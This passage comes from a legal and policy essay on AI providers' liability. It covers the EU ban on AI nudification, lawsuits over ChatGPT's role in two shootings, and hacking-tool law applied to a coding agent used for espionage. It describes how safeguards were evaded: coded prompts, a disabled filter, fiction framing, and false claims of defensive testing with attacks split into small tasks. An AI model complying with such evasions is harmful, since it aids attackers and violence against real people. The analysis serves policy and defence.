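| Abuse detection | Looks for patterns such as repeated attempts | Provider cannot see the attempts |
| Notice and action | Lets victims report misuse and get a response | Provider can change only later versions |

In a recital, the European Parliament and Council consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. On that reading, a provider could comply even if a few images get through. But the article uses the stricter phrase "reliably prevent", and in EU law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Providers also have to plan for users who get around their safeguards without significant technical modification, for example by describing nudity in coded language.

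The state of the art will improve, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028. This gives providers a reason to keep up with competitors, though a small company may not be able to afford the best classifiers. Measures must be reasonable for the specific system, so they can differ somewhat between products. The regulation does not specify how far a lack of money can excuse a weaker filter.

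Testing is also difficult. A developer can test for adult images with photographs of consenting staff, as the Reuters reporters did, but trying to make a model produce child abuse material may itself be a crime. The ban excludes activities for which national law provides a defence, and the recitals give testing of safeguards as an example. A provider may therefore be able to run a thorough test in one member state but not in another.

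The Commission is preparing guidelines that could resolve some of these doubts. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers must already comply with the ban.

### Applying the rule to three products

A dedicated undressing app is the easiest case. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes services that need only an email address and an ordinary portrait, with the first few pictures free. Their purpose is to make prohibited images, so Article 5 bans them whatever else they can do. If an operator claims that the app is only for consenting adults, the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box that the uploader ticks would hardly be enough, because the uploader has a reason to lie.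 The app might comply if it checked the identity of the person in the photograph and obtained her consent directly.

The ban is difficult to enforce against these apps. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites remained accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but the national authorities that mostly enforce it may struggle to identify operators or collect fines from them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The operator of an app with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000, which it might treat as a business expense. Cutting off the app's customers could be more effective. The Commission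 has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms (Euronews, *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect*, 2026).

A hosted general editor with filters is lawful if the filters and follow-up are good enough. Its provider can use every safeguard in the table, such as refusing to remove clothing from photographs of real people and suspending accounts that keep trying. A provider that learns a phrase defeats its filter and doesn't fix the problem for weeks would probably be in breach, even if the filter was excellent at launch. Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed this test for any pictures that showed intimate parts, but the Commission cannot penalise those events under the ban because they came before it. The amended Act gives the Commission enforcement powers over AI embedded in a very large platform, so it could act against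 similar failures by Grok on X today.

The rule is least certain for a downloadable image model. Open-source release is no exemption, because the AI Act's exception for open-source systems does not extend to the practices in Article 5. But Article 5 concerns AI "systems", and the Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. A developer who publishes an editing program with the model clearly supplies a system. One who publishes only the weights can argue that the person who adds an interface is the provider. The recitals mention open-source releases when discussing corrective measures, so legislators evidently expected the rule to reach some of them. (Separate duties apply to the providers of general-purpose models.)

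It is also unclear what counts as a significant technical modification. Users of early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by changing a line or two of code. Such a change is hardly significant, so a developer should not rely on such a filter. Retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs probably is significant. Small add-on files that teach a model a new subject fall between these extremes. One person makes the file, and thousands of others load it in seconds. Loading it is trivial if the test is what the final user has to do, but could be significant if the test is how much the model changes. The original developer may have had nothing to do with the file.

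The safest course for the developer of a downloadable model is to clean the training data thoroughly, since that safeguard lasts longest. But a model trained without nudity may be worse at anatomy and at lawful art. According to the recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, and corrective measures can reflect how a system was released. A court might therefore accept less correction from a developer who cannot recall old copies. The court would find it harder to accept a release with no durable safeguards, because the developer knew before publishing that it would lose control of the model.

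### Why this harm got a foreseeability rule

Legislators could require prevention here partly because blocking these images does little harm to innocent users, whereas blocking suspicious messages or DNA orders can stop legitimate business and research. There are few good reasons to create a realistic nude of an identifiable person without her consent, and none requires a general image editor to undress strangers. A filter can detect nudity and a real person's photograph but not consent, so it may wrongly refuse a consenting adult, but that only prevents her from making one picture.

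Harmful requests were also far more common on Grok than in the earlier example of a host with 100 harmful calls in a million. If only 5% of requests to an image editor were harmful, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would correctly flag 45 of every 1,000 requests and wrongly flag 9 or 10. About 83% of its flags would be right, compared with less than 1% in the earlier example. The real share of unlawful requests in January is unknown, but about 65% of images in one sample were sexualised, so it is hard to argue that checking would have burdened mostly innocent people.

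The harm can also begin before anybody shares the picture. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, argued that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly addressed the spread of images on platforms and left a gap for AI providers and deployers. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, described the ban as "stopping it at source". Victims can ask a website to delete a picture but cannot be sure that nobody has kept a copy, so prevention matters more here than for a fake review.

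Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer while regulators leave existing ones unenforced. Her criticism is strong for Grok on X, where the Commission already had the power to act but had not finished its case after ten months. It is weaker for undressing apps that do not depend on a large platform, because the older duties largely did not cover them.

Politics and timing also made the ban easier to pass. The scandal produced millions of public examples, the victims included children, and the EU already had an open bill to which it could add a ban. Few politicians wanted to defend the product. Legislators might find it much harder to write such a rule for fraud or hacking, because providers would have to block outputs that many honest users need.

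## ChatGPT and planned violence: what a provider learns from conversations

A filter for intimate images can look for nudity, but an answer that helps someone plan violence may look ordinary. A person who asks when a student union is busiest may want to avoid the queues or to find a crowd to shoot at. The provider of a hosted model has more information than the seller of a map or a gun, because it receives everything the user types, sometimes over many months. After two mass shootings, American courts have to decide what a provider must do with that information.

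### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five or six others at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin in October 2026, according to ABC 17 News. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. A wounded student filed suit that summer, and in August another survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

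Joshi's complaint draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. Some of its allegations rest on quoted answers, while others are inferences.

| Allegation | Basis in the complaint | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT told Ikner when the student union was busiest | Quoted question and answer | Whether it affected his timing, since most students know that lunchtime is busy |
| ChatGPT told him how many deaths would bring a school shooting national coverage | Quoted answer | Whether it influenced his plans |
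| ChatGPT identified two guns from his photographs and explained how to use them | Description of the chats | Whether he needed the help |
| He consulted ChatGPT in a car park shortly before the attack | Joshi's "information and belief" | Whether he did |
| Months of friendly conversation emboldened him | Inference from hundreds of chats | His state of mind |

Prosecutors also say that ChatGPT advised Ikner on where and when an attack would claim the most victims (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The main dispute is therefore whether the answers were advice or only factual information. No court has yet made findings about them.

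Joshi argues that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to expect an attack. By her account, Ikner had discussed loneliness, suicide, guns and earlier school shootings, including one at FSU in 2014. But he had also asked for help with homework, exercise and dating. Her lawyers also read the logs knowing that an attack had followed. Ikner asked the most alarming questions, about what would happen after a shooting at FSU and what would happen to the shooter, on the day of the attack. The attack began just before noon, so even an immediate alert would have given police only a few hours.

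### What Joshi has to prove

Joshi's claims include wrongful death, gross negligence, products liability and failure to warn. In products law, failure to warn usually means failing to tell people about a product's dangers. Joshi accuses OpenAI of this, but she also argues that it should have designed ChatGPT to alert a human reviewer when a conversation suggested a planned attack. Treating the missing alert as a design defect may spare her from having to prove that OpenAI owed strangers a warning about one of its users. A judge could still decide that the design claim is really a claim that OpenAI owed them that warning.

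OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). As of 6 December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

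OpenAI could be liable if ChatGPT's answers made the attack easier, even if it had no duty to warn anyone about Ikner. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), Florida's highest court held that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others generally owes them reasonable care. That duty does not depend on any relationship with the victim. Joshi would still have to show that the answers made a difference, which may be her hardest task. By her own account the shotgun failed to fire, so ChatGPT's instructions for it contributed little to the deaths. She has a better argument about the handgun, if the evidence shows that ChatGPT told Ikner something he would not otherwise have known.

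*How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports that in 2025 another federal judge in Florida let negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed in *Garcia*, the case about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The ruling gives Joshi only limited help, because the teenager was the company's own user, whereas Chabba's death had nothing to do with any use he made of ChatGPT.

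### The attorney general's suit and proposed law

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing the logs. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". His comparison assumes knowledge of the plan, which a prosecutor would have to prove, because a person who gave the same answers without that knowledge would not be guilty of murder.

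On 1 June 2026 Uthmeier also filed a civil complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Florida state court. The case moved to federal court, but in September a judge sent it back for lack of jurisdiction over the state's consumer-protection claims (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to block the development of ChatGPT and restrict the company. The request goes much further than the shooting seems to justify, since OpenAI could report dangerous users and still develop ChatGPT.

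Uthmeier has also proposed a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity" (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). The law's reach would depend heavily on how it defined participation. If the definition included any answer a criminal found useful, it would cover a chatbot that told a robber when a bank opens.

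### Tumbler Ridge: a user OpenAI had already banned

In the Florida case, Joshi alleges that ChatGPT never sent the conversations to a human reviewer, but in a Canadian case reviewers did look at them. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and brother, five students and an educational assistant.

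O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days later:

1. In June 2025 an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account.
2. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police.
3. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".
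4. After her name became public in February, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. It gave that account to the police.

The Wall Street Journal reported that she had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence, and that employees discussed calling the police but decided against it (凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026)). Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

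OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated flags.

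Some of this work had begun months before the letter, and before the shooting. But the looser criteria affect an already closed account only if someone reviews it again. The minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would recheck old cases and report any that met the new standard. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, which covered the agreement in *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

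Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The families also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the attack. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all the shooter's ChatGPT logs secret, though she allowed redactions of tactical advice and guidance on making weapons (CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). She ruled only on secrecy, but called ChatGPT's responses to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue".

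In its motion to dismiss, which became public in less redacted form on 7 December, OpenAI denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but the plaintiffs could also use them to ask why so many refusals on a user's accounts did not prompt another review. Mother Jones magazine has reported that ChatGPT also told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fiction.

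The aiding-and-abetting claim looks weaker than the negligence claim. Under *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court's decision about Islamic State's use of social media, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI consciously took part in the wrongful act. Banning one account and failing to notice a second are both poor evidence of that.

### Duties to warn since Tarasoff

OpenAI's reference to psychotherapists comes from a California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

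American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court applied an exception for defendants who have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. It held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim, which may mean warning her or calling the police. The court did not impose the same duty on the campus police, who also knew about the threat but had no special relationship with the patient or the victim.

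The relationship matters because a therapist has agreed to treat the patient, is trained to assess him, and can question him further or seek to have him committed to hospital. The need for an identifiable victim became clearer in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court found no duty to warn, partly because a general warning to the neighbourhood would have done little good. California later passed a statute limiting therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

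Other states have different rules. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's highest court extended the duty of mental health professionals to all foreseeable victims of their patients. In 1991, a Florida appeals court refused to adopt the *Tarasoff* duty, although the legislature has since required psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police. Joshi's case depends mainly on Florida law, so these decisions help her less than they would help a plaintiff in Washington.

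OpenAI has a good argument that it is not in a therapist's position. It has not agreed to treat its users, and it cannot examine them or have them committed. ChatGPT does remember personal details and give advice on mental health, and users may confide in it more than in any professional, but their trust does not give OpenAI a therapist's training or powers. If knowledge of a threat was not enough to create a duty for the police in *Tarasoff*, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a software company.

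The requirement of an identifiable victim would also exclude many chatbot cases. FSU has more than 40,000 students, and OpenAI's reviewers apparently saw no specific plan in Van Rootselaar's first account. A North Carolina lawsuit fits the requirement better, because it alleges that ChatGPT wrote a woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

Courts could create a new duty for AI providers without treating them as therapists, but legislatures could define it more precisely. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that proposals to restrict young people's access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want Canada to bring consumer chatbots under a broader law on online harm.

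### Reporting among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, too many to know each of them well, as a therapist with fifty patients may. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations, trained staff who read them in context, and a deeper investigation of the most serious cases. The company notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

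The outcome depends on how strictly staff apply that standard. In a hypothetical year, reviewers read 50,000 alarming accounts, 20 of which belong to people planning an attack.

| Rule for referring a user to the police | Attackers referred | Other users referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has stated a target, means and timing | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| The reviewer sees a real possibility of violence | 15 | 4,985 | 0.3% |

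Under the looser rule, OpenAI would find ten more attackers but refer 4,940 more people who were not planning anything, or 494 for each extra attacker. Most of the fraud filter's flags were mistakes for the same reason: real cases are so rare. Preventing a school shooting would easily justify 494 unnecessary conversations with a trained officer, but a mistaken referral does much more harm if it brings armed police to the door of someone in a mental health crisis. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the local police respond, which OpenAI does not control.

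Referrals can work well when the threat is specific. OpenAI reported Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, to the FBI after he repeatedly threatened his former girlfriend and described a plan to attack her (Gestión, *Condenan en Florida a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato*, 2026). He pleaded guilty in a stalking case (Colton, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, 2026). Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, but few people would argue that OpenAI was wrong to report him.

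The harms of reviewing conversations are harder to see. Staff read private conversations that turn out to be fiction, research or anger. Some people have unwanted violent thoughts as a symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder and will never act on them, but their messages could alarm a reviewer. If they fear a visit from the police, they may stop asking for help. Under its earlier policy, OpenAI already treated self-harm differently from threats to others, and did not refer self-harm cases to the police out of respect for users' privacy.

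One of the dissenting judges in *Tarasoff* similarly predicted that a therapist's duty to warn would keep dangerous patients away from treatment and so increase violence. There is some evidence that he was right. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted such duties at different times, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. The comparison cannot rule out every other cause, and the effect for AI companies could be smaller because talking to a chatbot is not treatment. A provider could also drive dangerous users to other AI tools and lose its chance to notice what they do next. OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar complained about its newer model, announced that she would use other AI tools, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

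Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would rather companies be open about their practices than report more users. Openness would also help with reporting, because if companies published how many users they referred and what happened afterwards, outsiders could replace the invented figures above with real ones. But transparency alone would not have helped Zhou's former girlfriend, so it is a poor substitute for reporting a specific threat against a named person.

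### Does looking for danger create liability?

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are suing over an account that OpenAI's staff reviewed, while Joshi is suing over chats that she says nobody reviewed. A provider that doesn't review conversations can still be sued, but the suit may be harder to win. Joshi has to persuade a court that OpenAI should have known about the danger, whereas the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can start from what reviewers read and decided. If a court decides that providers owe a duty to potential victims, a provider that monitors conversations will have created much of the evidence against itself.

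Monitoring is less likely to create the duty. Under a common-law rule, someone who voluntarily undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. But liability normally requires that the carelessness increased the danger, that somebody relied on the protection, or that the person had taken over another's duty to the victim. OpenAI's review did not obviously put anyone in Tumbler Ridge in more danger than if nobody had looked, and people there had no reason to know about it. Reliance could become easier to argue now that the company publicly describes when it calls the police.

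American law has penalised monitoring before. In 1991 a court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory publication it carried without review. In 1995 another court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove this penalty, but the law may not protect answers a chatbot composes itself.

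Careful monitoring can also help a defendant. If a provider ran a good detection system and responded reasonably to what it found, it has evidence that it was not negligent, even if its decision proved wrong. If it ignored an obvious risk, a court may find that it had constructive knowledge. Improving the system afterwards is fairly safe in American courts, because plaintiffs generally cannot use later precautions to prove earlier negligence. OpenAI could therefore loosen its referral criteria without conceding that the old ones were careless.

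Federal law on child sexual abuse material could be a model for a law on threats of violence. Online providers must report apparent material when they learn of it, and the law protects them from most legal claims over those reports. But it does not require them to search for the material, so a provider that never looks has much less to report. A similar law on threats would be harder to apply, because a reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image more confidently than a genuine plan for violence. It would also need to require reasonable effort at detection, or the reporting duty would fall most heavily on providers that already look for threats.

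## Hacking tools and a coding agent used for espionage

A network scanner lists the computers on a network and the services they run. Security staff use one to find forgotten servers before an attacker does, and attackers use the same program on other people's networks. Many companies also hire specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. A realistic test closely resembles a crime and is lawful only because the system's owner agreed to it, but nobody can tell from the software whether the owner agreed. Governments faced this problem when they wrote laws against making and distributing hacking tools, and companies that host AI coding agents now face it whenever a customer asks for help with a security task.

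### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

Governments signed the main treaty on computer crime in Budapest in November 2001. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints it with the official explanatory report. Countries that join must punish four things when people do them intentionally and without right: entering a computer system, intercepting private data, damaging data, and seriously hindering a system. Article 6 extends this to people who produce, sell, import, distribute or otherwise make available tools for those crimes, although a country can opt out of most of it. For a computer program, a prosecutor has to prove two things:

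- the program is "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the four crimes
- the accused intended that someone use it for one of them

Article 6 expressly leaves out people with another purpose, such as authorised testing or protecting a system.

The drafters argued at length about the word "primarily". They expected that prosecutors would find it almost impossible to prove a tool was designed exclusively for crime. But if the offence had covered every tool, guilt would have depended on intent alone. They settled on tools designed primarily for crime, which they thought would usually exclude dual-use tools. They also required direct intent, to protect companies that sell attack tools for defensive purposes.

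Article 6 therefore does not cover someone who writes a scanner, even if she knows that criminals use it, because she did not design it mainly for them. It does not cover a researcher who writes a virus to test her own laboratory's defences, because she intends no crime. It also does not cover someone who gives an ordinary scanner to a thief and wants the theft to succeed, but the treaty has a separate article on aiding and abetting for such cases.

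### The German and British offences

Germany put Article 6 into its criminal code in 2007. The new section 202c set a penalty, at the time, of up to a year in prison for preparing certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" was such a crime. The section left out the word "primarily", which alarmed people who worked in security. Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court: the head of a penetration-testing firm, a professor who put security tools on a public website, and a Linux user who had installed the popular scanner nmap. The professor knew that a few of his students had misused the tools and had told them to stop.

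In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected all three complainants' cases because none of them risked prosecution, but its reasoning may have helped them more than a victory would have. It held that the law does not cover a program merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The developer must have written or modified it with a criminal use in mind, and there must be outward evidence of that intention, such as features of the program itself or advertising aimed at illegal uses. American judges looked for similar evidence in *Grokster*. There was no such evidence about nmap, so what the professor knew about his students did not matter.

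The head of the testing firm had a harder case, because his staff also used real malware from anonymous hacker forums. The court accepted that criminals had probably written this malware to commit crimes, but the firm obtained it for tests its clients had ordered and so was not preparing an offence. The court suggested that he could reduce any remaining risk by documenting his procedures and each client's permission.

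It was less lenient about passing malware on. Most German commentators think conditional intent, which means expecting the misuse and accepting it, is enough for this offence. On that view, someone who posts malware openly on the internet may be guilty even if her own purpose is lawful. The treaty's drafters had wanted to require direct intent.

The Chaos Computer Club, an association of German hackers, told the court that programs have no clear purpose apart from the situation in which someone uses them. The court responded by looking for the purpose in the developer's conduct. As with the *Sony* test for video recorders, developers can apply this test on the day of release, but it also protects tools made in good faith that mostly criminals go on to use.

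Britain has no design test. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which the government's legislation site prints under *Computer misuse offences*, a person commits an offence by supplying any article, including a program or data, "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a computer crime or help with one. The maximum sentence is two years. (Making or supplying an article with the intention that someone use it this way is also an offence.)

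The word "likely" is hard to apply here. Suppose a million people download a scanner and 1,000 of them use it to break into systems. Its author can be certain that someone will misuse the program, but the chance that any particular copy will be misused is one in 1,000. She could therefore be breaking the law if "article" means the program in general, but not if it means each copy.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance tells prosecutors to consider what the tool does and how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it, for example whether the suspect sent it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Mere suspicion that someone will misuse the tool is not enough. Prosecutors should also ask whether it is sold through legitimate channels, widely used for lawful purposes and installed on many computers. These factors favour an established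 scanner much more than a tool that a researcher published last week. Lewys Martin, a defendant cited in the guidance, pleaded guilty to offences that included section 3A, but he had also attacked university and police websites himself, so an honest toolmaker can learn little from his case.

| Rule | Programs covered | State of mind required | Author who openly posts a scanner that some criminals use |
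|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Direct intent that someone use it for such a crime | Not guilty |
| German section 202c, as the court read it in 2009 | Written or modified for crime, with outward signs of that intention | Conditional intent is probably enough | Not guilty |
| British section 3A, supply offence | Any | Belief that criminal use is likely | Prosecution improbable, but the text leaves room for it |

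The CyberUp Campaign, which wants Parliament to reform the Act, argued in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) that only a change in the law could give security researchers the reassurance they need. That seems right, because guidance on when to prosecute does not give a researcher a defence in court.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A coding agent writes and runs software on a user's instructions. It is not designed primarily for crime, so its maker faces little risk of liability under the Convention or the German offence, even though the agent can carry out most of the steps in a computer break-in.

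In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reported that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

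People chose the targets. An operator entered the name of an organisation, and a framework that the group had built around Claude Code then directed the agent to examine the organisation's systems, look for weaknesses, collect passwords and sort through stolen data. According to Anthropic, the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical stage, it worked for one to four hours, then an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving an attack. In its shorter account, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. These included whether to move from examining systems to breaking into them, and which data to take.

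The agent sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic's safeguards eventually detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained. The company investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and working with the authorities. It then improved the classifiers it uses to detect hacking and began work on earlier detection. It did not say how long the group had been active before being detected, which would have helped show how well the monitoring worked.

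The operators are the easiest people to hold legally responsible, because they chose the victims and knew they had no permission. The group's framework also comes much closer to falling under Article 6 than any of its components do. Most of the tools that the agent operated were ordinary open-source penetration-testing programs. By connecting them to Claude Code for espionage, the group adapted lawful components into something whose main use was crime.

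### Doubts about the report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. These indicators are traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Beaumont added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could detect them. A University of Melbourne article, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also said that evidence was missing. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories.

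Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks the AI had actually sped up and how often people had to step in. The figure of 80 to 90% does not settle either question, because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and a simple scanner can also send thousands of requests. The figure also appears to exclude building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part and "human intensive". His own estimate, that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, is easier to interpret. He thought the agent let an operator do far more alone.

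Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and wondered whether they wanted attention. A simpler explanation is that the agent was good at the job. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including lone criminals and a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

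The later report answers some of the criticism by naming the Russian group's malware and including a section for indicators of compromise. Microsoft had also published an account of one of the group's methods in July 2026. But only the company that hosts a model can see the full record of what its agent did, so outsiders still have to rely largely on that company's account of how the work was divided between people and AI.

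### Harmful projects made of ordinary requests

The group got past Claude's safeguards partly by falsely claiming to work for security firms and to be carrying out defensive tests. It also had the framework divide each intrusion into small technical tasks and hand these to separate copies of the agent. One copy might list the services on a network, another check whether a login worked, and another summarise a database. A system administrator could ask for any of these in ordinary work. The framework kept track of how the tasks fitted together, so a filter that checked one request at a time could not detect the overall plan.

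As with the fraud filter, attackers are so rare that a single request is little evidence that a customer is one. Suppose one in 10,000 customers doing security work is an attacker, and a certain request is three times as common among attackers as among everyone else. A customer who makes that request still has only about a 0.03% chance of being an attacker.

Now suppose a customer makes eight different requests, each three times as common among attackers as among other customers. If the requests are independent, they multiply the odds that the customer is an attacker by 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, and the probability rises to about 40%. That is a good reason to have a person review the account, but not to report the customer to the police.

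However, the signs are not really independent. A penetration tester makes all eight requests too, because her job is to do what an attacker would do. Reading the whole session lets a provider tell an attacker or a tester from an administrator, but does little to tell the attacker from the tester. To do that, the provider has to look at the account over a longer period. Few testing firms have government agencies and chemical manufacturers in several countries as clients at once, and few work on all of them at several requests a second.

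This is much more demanding for a provider than filtering. The provider has to keep conversations for days or weeks and link them, which some customers pay it not to do. It also needs staff who can recognise an intrusion, and they will inevitably read the confidential work of honest security teams. Because a pattern takes time to appear, the provider may discover the campaign only after the attackers have succeeded somewhere.

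Attackers can also hide the pattern. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI access key stolen during an earlier intrusion, so the account's history may have looked legitimate. Others could split a project among several providers so that none saw enough to recognise the pattern, though providers can partly counter this by sharing what they learn, as Anthropic says it does. Attackers could also do the most revealing parts with an open-source agent that its maker cannot observe.

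A provider's legal position changes once an analyst concludes that an account belongs to a spy. If the provider keeps serving that account, a British prosecutor could argue that it is supplying articles that it believes someone will probably use for a crime. It is unclear whether access to a hosted agent counts as an article, but the code the agent writes for the customer very likely does.

### Verified access for security workers

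Blocking every request an attacker might make would also deny help to defenders. By 2026 the leading laboratories had begun to verify who their security customers were and to relax safeguards for those who passed. Like exporters, who must know their customers, these providers use information about the buyer to help judge requests whose purpose is unclear.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the better documented of the two main schemes. Anthropic distinguishes work that it will never allow from "high risk dual use" work, which it blocks by default but opens to defenders who apply. Together with its descriptions of what Anthropic leaves open to all users, this gives three levels:

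| Kind of work | Examples | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday security | Reviewing one's own code, fixing known flaws, sorting alerts | Any user |
| High-risk dual use | Checking that a flaw can be exploited, authorised penetration tests | Approved customers |
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Nobody |

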